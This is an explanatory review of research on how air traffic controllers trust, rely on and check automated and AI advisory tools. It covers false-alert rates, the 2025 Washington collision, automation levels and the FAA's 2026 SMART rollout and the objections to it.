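Controllers may also have rejected the replays because they dislike taking advice from a machine. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting readiness to trust automation, before any experience with a particular system. It was often high in the studies Westin reviewed, where people tended to expect more of an automated adviser than of a human one. After a mistake, though, they lost more trust in an automated adviser than in a human one and took longer to regain it.

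Westin and colleagues tested for bias with the five Swedish controllers by labelling the adviser "Human" in some runs and "Automation" in others. The controllers accepted all but one advisory across the two labels. When they had to compare the advisers by marking a point on a line between the two, they rated the human as slightly safer and closer to their own way of working, although both gave the same solutions. Some also said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. Five controllers and one rejection are too few to confirm a bias or rule one out.

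Surveys cover more people, but their questions concern imagined systems. In *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a survey by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), aviation professionals rated their comfort, trust and acceptance at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and two-thirds rejected at least one of eight hypothetical uses of AI. Controllers in *User experiences and expectations towards automation and safety in air traffic control* (2022) expected automation and workload to increase, and safety and situation awareness to decline. These surveys measure attitudes before a new tool is introduced, but they don't establish whether sceptical respondents go on to reject more of its advice.

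### Workload and fatigue

Busy traffic raised acceptance in the MUFASA experiment about as much as conformance did. Participants accepted 74.6% of advisories in the complex scenarios (8 to 14 aircraft in the sector) and 57.0% in the simple ones (3 to 8 aircraft). They also agreed with the advice more in the complex scenarios.

In their original article, the researchers suspected that people under time pressure had accepted advisories without fully evaluating them. In the thesis, Westin instead concluded that they had evaluated them adequately, and that in quiet traffic they had time to try alternatives. Several participants said afterwards that under high workload they had become reactive and cut short their own assessment of conflicts, which supports the original interpretation. Including a few wrong advisories would have helped settle the question, since people who were still checking would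 have rejected them. The complex and simple scenarios also contained different conflicts, so some of the gap may come from the conflicts themselves.

Either way, the result concerns reliance, and a busy controller may accept more advisories without trusting the tool any more.

Theories of automation use also include fatigue as an influence, but none of these experiments tested it. A tired controller might accept an advisory to avoid the effort of checking it, or might ignore the tool and stick to a familiar routine.

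### Experience and age

Westin expected experienced controllers to be less willing than trainees to accept the tool, because they have managed without it, are satisfied with their working methods and are confident in their ability. Trainees are less attached to a routine. The Swedish results showed the opposite, with the five controllers accepting 95% of advisories and the nine trainees 72%. But the two groups took part in separate experiments, so this isn't a fair comparison either. The MUFASA participants, whom the thesis calls experienced, averaged only two and a half years in the job.

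The largest source on age is EUROCONTROL's *Age, Experience and Automation in European Air Traffic Control* (2004), a survey of 1,079 controllers. Its background discussion says that older controllers may be less prepared to trust a new system, because they know every fault of the old one and have to start learning again. The survey did not measure this. The discussion also cites French research in which attitudes to computers depended on how much people had used them rather than on their age.

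The survey found that 31% of the oldest group had gone five years without a technical upgrade at work, compared with 15% of the youngest. EUROCONTROL took this as a sign that older controllers avoid new technology, but admitted that it was unclear how they could. Controllers don't choose when their centre replaces its equipment. Older staff may have been more likely to work at centres that modernised later, and those who coped worst with new systems may already have left.

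Age and experience are hard to separate because most controllers start young. A 55-year-old has usually done the job for decades, learned it on older equipment and grew up with less technology. Comparing controllers of the same age who joined at different times would help to isolate the effect of experience. Separating the effects of ageing and generation would take repeated surveys over many years, because everyone who is 55 in a given year was born at about the same time. The youngest controllers in the 2004 survey are now middle-aged and have used computers throughout their careers, so its findings about older controllers may no longer apply.

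## Which features of the tool affect trust?

People tend to trust a tool more when it is right more often. Researchers have discussed reliability more than any other influence on trust, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a study of how people use imperfect advice. People often underestimate a tool's reliability, perhaps because they expect automation to be perfect and every lapse surprises them. The study also cites earlier research suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without it when the aid is right less than about 70 to 75% of the time. Many use such an aid anyway, to save effort for other tasks.

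A single accuracy percentage doesn't show how a tool fails. Two tools can both be right 99% of the time even if one raises false alerts and the other misses real conflicts between aircraft.

### False alerts and misses

A conflict detector can make two kinds of error about a pair of aircraft. A false alert warns of a conflict when the aircraft would have stayed apart anyway, and a miss is a failure to alert when there is a real conflict.

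People react differently to false alerts and misses, according to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. False alerts make people less willing to act when an alert sounds. Wickens and Colcombe call this lower compliance, but it is better known as the "cry wolf" effect. Misses make people less willing to assume that all is well when the tool is silent. They call this lower reliance, using "reliance" more narrowly than usual.

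A controller who has checked thirty false alerts during a shift might finish a telephone call before looking at the next one. If the tool instead missed one aircraft overtaking another last week, the controller may go back to comparing every pair of aircraft at the same level, so the tool saves hardly any work even though all its alerts are true. Researchers find this second reaction harder to detect because a log of responses to alerts doesn't record it. They would have to track where the controller looks.

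Engineers can make a tool miss fewer conflicts but raise more false alerts, or the reverse, by changing how much evidence it needs before it raises an alert. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the FAA, explain that US safety alerts are designed to need relatively little evidence, because a missed conflict can end in a collision, which is much worse than an unnecessary descent. As a result, controllers get many false alerts.

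### Why most alerts can be false

Real conflicts are rare among all the pairs of aircraft that a detector examines, and this has a large effect on what an alert means. Take 10,000 pairs, of which 10 are in real conflict, and a detector that catches 99% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. On average it produces these results:

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
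| No conflict | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

Only 9.9 of the 109.8 alerts are true, or about one in eleven. The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is

P(conflict | alert) = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

where *b* is the share of pairs in real conflict (the base rate), *h* the share of conflicts that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless pairs that it flags. Here *hb* is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, and *f*(1 − *b*) is 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999, about ten times larger because harmless pairs are so common. The result is

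0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09

The detector classifies about 99% of all aircraft pairs correctly, but 91% of its alerts are false. It is far more reliable when it gives no alert, since only one in about 99,000 of those pairs is a real conflict. A controller is therefore right to doubt each alert but rely on the absence of one. Dismissing alerts unread would still be a mistake, because an alert raises the chance of a conflict from one in 1,000 to one in eleven.

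Catching every conflict would barely change the share of alerts that are true, but cutting the false-alert rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about half. The share also depends on how common conflicts are. If only one of the 10,000 aircraft pairs were in conflict and the false-alert rate stayed at 1%, about one alert in a hundred would be true. Controllers in sectors with different conflict rates could therefore form very different opinions of the same software.

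### Early and late alerts

An alert also has to come in time. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 20 seconds, and probably more, for a controller to notice an alert, decide what to do and tell the pilot, and for the aircraft to respond. A true alert that leaves less time than this may not prevent a loss of separation.

Software that predicts conflicts further ahead gives controllers more time but produces more false alerts, because the aircraft's movements are harder to predict. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft heading for the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn 20 degrees in 12 seconds. Software without information about the turn raises an alert, but the predicted conflict disappears when the aircraft turns.

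Some correct alerts are useless. If the controller is already telling a pilot to turn when the alert sounds, the alert distracts the controller and adds no information. Allendoerfer and colleagues count these as nuisance alerts, along with alerts for situations that need no action. A tool can therefore have a modest false-alert rate and a very high nuisance-alert rate.

### Do controllers ignore conflict alerts?

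The FAA commissioned the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to respond properly to alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues matched radio recordings to 607 conflict alerts, 231 from five en-route centres and 376 from facilities handling traffic near airports. Controllers responded to 38% of the en-route alerts and 56% of the alerts near airports. None of the alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep the required separation.

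Details of the alerts suggest that the low response rates had causes other than a cry-wolf effect. Of the aircraft that controllers responded to, 67% received the response before the alert activated. About half of the aircraft in the en-route alerts had a special status, such as military or training flights whose movements the controllers had often agreed in advance. Almost a third of en-route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for any response to have ended them.

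When the controller's first response came after the alert, the median delay was 88 seconds for an instruction and 78 seconds for a traffic advisory, which tells a pilot about another aircraft. The researchers concluded that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. In three cases the first response was an instruction clearly aimed at the conflict, and the median delay was about 4 seconds. This is consistent with controllers still taking urgent alerts seriously, though three cases are weak evidence.

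Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances or unnecessary. They appear to have added the alerts that received no response to those where the controller acted before the alert. For en-route alerts, 62% received no response, and the controller acted first in 67% of the remaining 38%, which gives a total of about 87%. This method counts an alert as unnecessary whenever the controller acted first, even if it would have helped had the controller been distracted.

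They also argued that the alerts were less than 70% reliable, the level below which people do better without an aid. That comparison is doubtful because reliability can mean either the share of all a tool's judgements that are right or the share of its alerts that are right. The detector in the example is 99% reliable by the first definition and 9% reliable by the second.

The warning that nuisance alerts desensitise controllers came from other fields, especially hospitals. In one cited study, anaesthetists acted on only 3.4% of operating-room alarms. The FAA recordings provided no test of the warning because they contained no case in which a controller ignored an alert and a loss of separation followed.

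Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, tested more directly whether controllers who get more false alerts respond worse to true ones. They examined radar tracks around 495 en-route alerts, of which 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded later. As in the FAA study, they often changed an aircraft's path before the alert. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports the same pattern for 497 alerts at five facilities.

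Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, whereas Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert algorithms substantially. The Wickens study is better evidence about the cry-wolf effect because it separated true alerts from false ones. However, it compared only a few centres, and none had a false-alert rate low enough to show how controllers behave when almost every alert is true. Neither study measured trust. Controllers may have distrusted the alerts but still checked them because their job requires it.

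False alert rates can be far higher than those Wickens and colleagues studied. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system for West African upper airspace in which experts classified 313 of 315 short-term conflict alerts (99.4%) over 11 months as false, so a controller who ignored every alert would have been right in all but two cases. The researchers suggest that if false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers might begin to disregard the other alarms too.

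### The alert before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter's crew had said they could see the jet and had taken responsibility for avoiding it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found that the tower's conflict alert activated about 26 seconds before the collision. The aircraft were then 1.6 miles apart, according to an NTSB presentation.

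The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter and responded about 6 seconds after the alert began. He asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. Someone in the Army helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment, and the crew did not receive that instruction. The controller did not issue a safety alert, the standard urgent warning that gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a manoeuvre. The NTSB found that a safety alert with such instructions could have enabled either crew to avert the collision.

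The investigators attributed his response mainly to workload and expectation. He was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, and asking a question took less mental effort than composing a safety alert. He also expected the helicopter to keep clear, as helicopters there normally did.

Controllers at the tower said they often received false alerts for aircraft on diverging paths. Alerts were audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the last half hour, though some of these were the same alert continuing. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, Wilson (2026) called desensitisation "a concern". The NTSB made no finding that false alerts had weakened this controller's response. The controller also replied in six seconds, which is quick for someone already talking to another aircraft.

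The NTSB criticised how the system presents alerts. Three algorithms detect different kinds of danger, but all trigger the same sound and flashing label, so the controller has to work out how serious the situation is. The NTSB concluded that clearer cues about severity would probably help controllers react faster to the most critical alerts, and recommended that the FAA add them. In 2007, Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended testing graded alerts. Their main proposal was to grade alerts by urgency, which is different from showing how confident the software is.

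### Errors that controllers can predict

Controllers can work around a fault if they know when to expect it. Allendoerfer and colleagues transcribed a conversation in which a pilot asked why a normal approach kept setting off low-altitude warnings. The controller thought someone had programmed the warning system with the wrong altitudes near the airport, and explained where in the descent the warnings would start. The controller had little trust in the warning on this approach, but could reasonably trust it elsewhere.

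When software fails without a visible pattern, controllers can't tell which of its outputs to check. They have to check all of them or accept some risk with each one. This could be a particular problem with learned models, whose errors may depend on combinations of inputs that nobody has noticed.

Tools also tend to make more errors on difficult problems, where people most want help. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of compliance with automation, people who find a task hard may depend more on the aid, even when their own judgement would be better. But if the aid's errors are obvious, they may trust and use it less. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system to tell them about it but complied less with its alerts.

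### How much the tool does by itself

A tool may gather information, analyse it, recommend an action or carry one out. The further it goes along this sequence, and the more it does at each stage, the higher its degree of automation. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which a higher degree of automation generally reduced workload and improved routine performance. It also left people less aware of the situation and less able to take over when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

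Griffiths and colleagues compared two levels of automation at the University of Western Australia, with 204 students in a simplified en-route simulation. Half the students used lower automation, which highlighted pairs of aircraft converging at the same level and left the student to decide whether they would conflict. The other half used higher automation, which resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with a total of 30 conflicts. Both versions handled 24 of these and missed the same six, which the student had to notice and resolve.

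When students caught a conflict that the automation had missed, those with the higher automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it. An aircraft at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they resolved. The higher-automation group reported somewhat lower workload, but that difference could have been due to chance.

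The higher-automation group also trusted their tool more, by almost one standard deviation, although both tools missed the same conflicts. They may have trusted it more because it did more. Alternatively, the lower-automation group may have trusted their tool less because it also highlighted 18 pairs of aircraft that came close without conflicting. The researchers had told the students that a highlighted pair was not necessarily a conflict, but some may still have counted these as false alerts.

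Higher trust sometimes went with better performance. Every three minutes, the simulation paused for students to rate their trust, workload, fatigue and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving the next conflict the tool missed were 1.36 times as high. When the groups were analysed separately, only the lower-automation group showed this clearly. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students learned to predict what the tool would and wouldn't highlight. Someone who knows what a tool tends to miss can feel more comfortable with it and also watch for those conflicts more closely.

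An earlier experiment by the same group found the reverse with higher automation. Students whose trust rose responded more slowly to missed conflicts, especially if they trusted the tool more than other students did. The new experiment did not reproduce this result, although it included a condition with the same higher automation and the same number of students. It therefore remains uncertain how small changes in trust affect the way people take over from automation.

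Workload had a more consistent effect within the new experiment. When a student's workload rose one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Increased fatigue also lowered the odds. Automation that reduces workload could therefore help people catch its errors, but it could also give them less reason to look for those errors.

### When the automation malfunctions

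The missed conflicts in the Australian simulation were silent failures, but a tool can also report success when it has failed. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which this happened. Twenty professional controllers in Toulouse managed dense en-route traffic for 24 minutes, and the analysis used data from 17 of them. For the first eight minutes, they had extra tools, including a solver that separated aircraft by slightly changing their speeds and marked them with a clock symbol. The tools then disappeared for eight minutes. When they returned, the solver marked some conflicts as managed without solving them, and the conflict detection tool displayed incoherent conflicts.

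Wrongly marking a pair of aircraft as safe may be worse than failing to flag a conflict. If the tool shows nothing, the controller can still find the conflict on the next scan, but a safe mark gives them a reason to skip that pair.

Borghini and colleagues tested whether EEG recordings could track controllers' performance. They derived indices of workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort, and found that stronger connections among these were associated with better performance. Their performance score combined an expert's rating, the controller's self-rating and how quickly the controller answered a question that appeared every minute, so it only partly measured how well controllers handled traffic and did not measure trust. All participants also encountered the malfunctions last, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the malfunctions from those of practice or tiredness.

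### What students can show about controllers

Students are easier to recruit than controllers. Griffiths and colleagues had 102 students in each group, enough to detect moderate differences that a trial with 16 controllers could easily miss. They could also control exactly which conflicts the tool missed. Such experiments are good for testing whether a feature of a tool can change trust or performance, and in which direction.

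They are much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in an operations room. The Australian students had about an hour of training and practice on the simulation, and the only manoeuvre they could use was a climb of 1,000 feet. Controllers have practised finding conflicts for years and often act before an alert, so they depend less on the tool to notice a problem. On the other hand, the tool's frequent failures probably kept the students more watchful than controllers would be at work.

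False alarms weakened people's responses in other settings, but Wickens and colleagues did not find this "cry wolf" effect in field data from en-route controllers. This is a reason for caution in applying results from other settings to controllers. Griffiths and colleagues call for tests with experts in more realistic simulations. However, they failed to reproduce their own earlier result even with students of similar age from the same university, so using professionals would not remove every uncertainty.

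## How do training, responsibility and working culture affect trust?

Controllers learn what a tool is good for partly from instructors and colleagues. Their employer decides how much training they get, whether they can overrule the software and what happens to them after a mistake. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) examined how trust develops under these conditions in UK air traffic control. Their study is part of Project Bluebird, the partnership behind Hawk and Falcon, but it is about the tools controllers already use.

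### Trust in colleagues and in equipment

Procter and Rouncefield used ethnography, which involves watching people at work and asking them about it. They observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulator sessions. They also held discussions, averaging an hour, with twelve controllers and with instructors at a national training college. They searched the transcripts for recurring themes.

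UK controllers work in watches, which are groups of controllers, assistants and engineers on the same shift pattern. Members of a watch learn how far they can trust each other's skills, which matters whenever an aircraft passes between sectors. The controllers of the two sectors agree on the heading and level at which the aircraft will enter the next sector, and the receiving controller plans around that agreement. Controllers consider it bad controlling to deliver the aircraft other than as agreed.

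Controllers learn about equipment by using it. One controller described a tool that showed many potential conflicts for an aircraft the controller wanted to climb. At least half were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at weeding out the false ones. Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but was wary of the occasional situations that had caught them out before. These figures are impressions, and the two controllers may have been talking about different tools.

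Procter and Rouncefield call this uneven pattern the "contours" of trust, meaning that a tool deserves more trust in some situations than in others and that controllers know roughly which situations those are. This is close to what Lee and See call specificity. The pattern may help explain why controllers in the EUROCONTROL simulation objected to giving a tool a trust score of 57%. A controller who trusts a tool completely in most situations and hardly at all in a few has no obvious way to express that as one number.

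Controllers also learn from each other by noticing which levels and shortcuts their colleagues use and talking about why. Watches differ in how they use the same equipment, and one controller said they always had. Some differences that look like personal style may therefore be habits of the watch. A trial that recruits individuals from several watches could easily miss this.

Procter and Rouncefield call the wider arrangement a "trust architecture". It includes formal training, everyday experience and the informal sharing of tips, and it lets controllers work safely with tools that are sometimes wrong. The researchers consider the informal parts just as important as the training. The concept is still loose, because they don't set out all its components or examine what happens when one is missing. They also report no separate findings on how trainees come to trust their instructors.

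### Would this work for AI tools?

Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect AI tool can be useful, provided controllers can recognise when to doubt it. They want controllers to be trained in each tool's strengths and weaknesses, and to get explanations that help them link its behaviour to the circumstances.

That conclusion is plausible, but the study did not test it. The researchers watched people use current tools and did not compare controllers' beliefs about a tool with its actual record. A controller who dismisses a certain kind of alert may know that it is always false, or may not have seen a true one yet.

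Learned models could also make it harder for controllers to find out where a tool is unreliable, because an update can change its errors. Suppose controllers have discovered that a tool overestimates how fast heavy aircraft climb. Retraining may remove that weakness and introduce another, which the developers may not know about either.

Rare errors also make it hard for controllers to learn when a tool fails. If one advisory in 2,000 is wrong and each controller receives 20 per shift, a controller would see a wrong one about once in 100 shifts and could take years to notice a pattern. Thirty controllers who told each other about every error would have a new example every three or four shifts. Sharing errors could therefore be much more valuable with a reliable tool than with a poor one, whose faults each controller soon discovers alone. It could also spread misplaced distrust if one memorable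 failure became all that thirty people knew about the tool.

### Training with errors included

Trainee controllers practise in simulators and then handle live traffic beside an instructor, who can take over. A centre could introduce an advisory tool in much the same way, starting in a simulator and moving on to light traffic.

Instructors can plant wrong advisories in a simulator, so they know which ones are wrong. They could close the route that a proposed turn depends on, let the trainee accept the turn, and then show the information the tool lacked. A trainee who sees only correct advisories practises accepting them but not checking them. But a simulator full of wrong advisories would make trainees distrust the tool more than they should. Instructors would have to explain that the planted errors illustrate when the tool fails and are much more frequent than real ones.

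The controllers in the UK study could spot spurious alerts because they knew how to find conflicts themselves. A new controller who trains with an advisory tool from the first day might never fully develop that skill, and would then have little basis for rejecting the tool's advice. Regular practice without the tool would help, but short-staffed centres may not have time for it.

### Reporting errors without automatic blame

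Informal sharing works within a watch, but information reaches other centres and the developers only if someone files a report. A controller who has issued a clearance based on a wrong advisory may worry about the consequences of reporting it.

Aviation deals with this worry through "just culture", a principle adopted in EU law. Under it, organisations don't punish staff for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but do hold them to account for gross negligence and deliberate violations. In the United States, the FAA and the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), run a voluntary programme that lets controllers report safety problems, including their own errors, generally without punishment.

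Such reports could be particularly useful with an advisory tool. If a controller accepts a bad turn suggested by the tool and corrects it a minute later, the log shows an accepted advisory followed by another clearance. Only the controller can explain that the advisory was a mistake and how they noticed it. But reports can't show how often a tool is wrong, because nobody reports an error they haven't noticed. A drop in reports could mean the tool has improved or controllers have stopped checking it.

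Blame can also change reliance directly. If managers excuse controllers who follow a wrong advisory but reprimand those who override a right one, controllers will tend to accept more advisories. If managers do the opposite, controllers will tend to reject more. This changes how readily controllers accept advisories (*c*) but not how well they tell right ones from wrong ones (*d′*), and it may not change their trust at all.

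If a centre requires a written reason for every rejected advisory but not for accepted ones, controllers will probably accept more advisories, especially when traffic is heavy. A manager who reads the log could mistake this for growing trust. Asking for reasons in a random sample of both kinds of decision would be fairer and would show more about how controllers decide.

### Who is responsible for a clearance?

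Airliners carry a collision avoidance system with unusually clear rules about responsibility. If it issues a climb or descent command, the crew must normally comply, even if a controller has instructed otherwise. Once the crew reports this, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre until the aircraft is back on its clearance.

Controllers remain responsible when they use advisory tools, so they have good reason to check each advisory, but they may have neither the time nor the information to do so. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, has long held that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data if they had no means of checking it.

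A means of checking is harder to define when the output comes from a learned model. A controller can compare a proposed heading with the traffic on the screen, but can't examine how the model chose it. An explanation might help the controller catch a mistake, but it might also weaken their defence after an accident. A lawyer could argue that the warning signs were on the display, even if the controller had only a few seconds to read them.

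Legal responsibility also varies between countries. In the United States, people harmed by a federal controller's negligence generally have to sue the government rather than the controller, who can still face discipline. Elsewhere, prosecutors have brought criminal charges. After two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, killing 71 people, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company that was controlling the aircraft, of negligent homicide. If advice from a machine-learning model contributed to an accident, a court might also have to consider the responsibility of the developer, the provider that bought the tool and the managers who decided how much training to give.

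It is uncertain how much any of this affects controllers' trust. A controller might think a tool is excellent and still reject its less familiar proposals, because the controller is accountable for the outcome. An experimenter who looked only at the rejections would conclude that the controller distrusted the tool.

### SMART in Washington

Many of these questions arose in practice in September 2026, when the FAA began using SMART, its AI-supported system for coordinating schedules and routes before aircraft depart. Air Space Intelligence, which already supplies software to airlines, is building SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). The company is also replacing the decades-old software at the FAA's national command centre with a new system, which SMART enhances.

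According to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, the FAA originally planned to start SMART in en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above. The limited launch on 21 September covered the area around Washington. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that the system is meant to let FAA staff consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days in advance. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes it as a planning layer that leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

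Accounts differ slightly on who decides whether to follow the tool's recommendations. Belmore (2026), in *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*, reported that local managers decide. Willis (2026), in *Panic as Trump admin rolls out 'actually insane' flight tool*, cited a New York Times report in which officials said controllers themselves could follow or ignore the recommendations.

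If a manager accepts a plan that sends 15 extra flights through a sector, the controller at that sector's radar screen has to handle them. The controller can still turn or climb any of the aircraft, but can't easily undo the plan. They may rely on SMART's forecast without having seen it, and if they disagreed with it, they would also be disagreeing with the manager who accepted the plan.

Learning when to trust such a system could also be difficult. A controller who accepts a bad heading usually sees the result within minutes. With SMART, staff might delay several flights to prevent congestion predicted for four in the afternoon. If the afternoon is quiet, they may not know whether the delays worked or there was never going to be a problem. Staff could learn more by comparing forecasts with what happened on days when they made no changes, though those would tend to be days when the predicted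 problem looked minor.

The FAA and the company present SMART mainly as a way to reduce delays. In the FAA's contract announcement, Administrator Bryan Bedford said it would also ease controllers' workload, and Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, called the technology commercially proven. Its commercial use has been largely with airlines. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) mentions sceptics who wonder whether software that helps airline dispatchers can be scaled up to the whole country. Unlike an airline planning its own flights, the FAA has to balance the interests of competing airlines.

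### Objections to the launch

On the day of the launch, Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the system to be suspended. According to Belmore, Beyer had been told that controllers were not consulted on the design and received no training before local airports adopted the system. He wanted controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests first. Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford later eased some of his worries.

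Other House members were still concerned and asked the FAA to pause SMART in a letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had heard from several sources that frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. They also warned that overworked people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations.

Their most detailed questions were about working procedures. They asked how much weight staff should give a recommendation, whether controllers and traffic management specialists could override one that local leadership had accepted, and how the FAA would record overrides. They also asked whether NATCA had been consulted and whether the FAA had met any obligations to bargain with staff. They pointed out that White House guidance classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact", which requires testing before deployment, an independently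 reviewed impact assessment and operator training. They asked whether the government had applied that classification to SMART.

Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, reported that the lawmakers also wanted to know who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to a safety incident. The FAA has said that its staff retain authority over decisions, but that leaves open how responsibility would be divided among the specialist who reviewed a recommendation, the manager who accepted it and the controller who received the traffic.

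The claims about training and consultation are second-hand, and the lawmakers did not name their sources. If they are correct, staff had little chance to learn the system's weaknesses before using it. The lawmakers also understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before wider deployment. An evaluation starting at launch would have ended on 20 December, but AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reported that the FAA had extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres in November.

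### The position of the controllers' union

NATCA has been more favourable to new technology than the congressional critics. It represents both traffic management coordinators, who plan traffic flows, and controllers, who handle the resulting traffic (Daniels, 2025, *Written Testimony of Nick Daniels*). In April 2026 its president, Nick Daniels, called new technology a "force multiplier" that would let controllers spend more time on critical work (Michigan Public, 2026, *'We can do better,' FAA head says*). He did not expect it to compete with controllers for jobs. He has also described SMART as preplanning and said that humans will continue to separate aircraft.

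The union offers its support but also expects to be involved. In July 2026, NATCA (2026) announced that it had joined an industry group, and Daniels said the people who operate and maintain the airspace system "must have a seat at the table". Controllers could help improve a tool because they know about local procedures and awkward traffic that engineers may overlook. By taking part, they could also learn where the tool fails. But people may favour a tool because they helped to design it, and a few representatives can't pass on everything they learn to thousands of colleagues. Testing is therefore more useful if it includes controllers who had no part in the design.

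The April and July statements came before the launch, so they express hopes for technology and modernisation rather than experience with SMART. A union president's position is also not a measure of members' trust. In September 2025, NATCA (2025) reported that its safety chair, John Murdock, had said controllers did not use AI in their daily work, so most would have had little experience from which to judge it.

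Staff shortages complicate the union's hopes. In The Hill's *National Air Traffic Controllers Association president addresses staffing shortage*, Daniels said there were 10,800 certified controllers, about a quarter below the target of 14,335. The FAA has since reported about 11,000 controllers in its towers, its highest staffing in a decade, though the two figures may not cover the same group. The FAA hopes advanced simulators will cut new controllers' training time by up to 27%.

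A planning tool that spreads traffic more evenly could give tired controllers some relief. But controllers at a short-staffed facility have less time to train on the tool and fewer colleagues to discuss it with. If managers used the expected savings to justify leaving posts unfilled, controllers would have to rely on the forecasts even if they doubted them. Beyer objected to using AI as a substitute for rebuilding the workforce.

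### Public anxiety

Many of the strongest reactions to SMART came from people who would never use it. *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) discussed the FAA's overhaul in the context of rising public anxiety about AI. Willis quoted no controllers, but collected alarmed social media posts from people such as a technology vlogger, a comic-book illustrator and a photographer who vowed never to fly into Reagan National again.

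Airlines had different concerns. Days before their chief executives praised SMART in the FAA's launch announcement, airlines had been unable to find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), which relayed Politico's reporting.

The FAA's assurance that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft may calm passengers, but it is less useful to a traffic manager deciding whether to delay 20 flights because of that afternoon's forecast. The manager needs to know how often similar forecasts have been right and in what weather they tend to fail. Records of accepted and rejected recommendations, matched with the traffic that followed, would provide some of this information. The lawmakers asked the FAA whether it keeps such records.

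## What are explanations meant to achieve, and what do regulators require?

A traffic manager who knew how often similar forecasts had been right could judge SMART's recommendations without knowing how the software works. An explanation, by contrast, is about a single output. It could affect what operators do in at least three ways, one of which doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

### Checking, learning and persuasion

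An explanation can help the controller check the advisory on the screen. For example, one tool proposed sending REK0365 through a gap that no longer existed, because nobody had entered PRE0405's new route around a thunderstorm. If the display draws the route that the tool assumed for PRE0405, the controller can see that it runs through the storm and reject the advisory. A message that reads "no traffic in the gap" would not expose the error, because the tool derives it from the same outdated route. To be useful for checking, an explanation has to include information that the controller can compare with another source, such as the weather display or what the pilot has just said on the radio.

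Explanations can also teach controllers when a tool tends to fail. A controller who has seen the tool's assumed routes a few dozen times may realise that they never include detours around bad weather. Suppose 20 of the tool's 200 advisories concern traffic near storms, and only 9 of those are right, compared with 171 of the other 180. The tool is right 90% of the time overall, but a controller who knows the pattern and carefully checks only the 20 advisories near storms will examine 11 of the 20 wrong ones. Knowing the pattern helps even when there is no time to read an explanation, provided that the errors follow a pattern people can recognise and that doesn't change.

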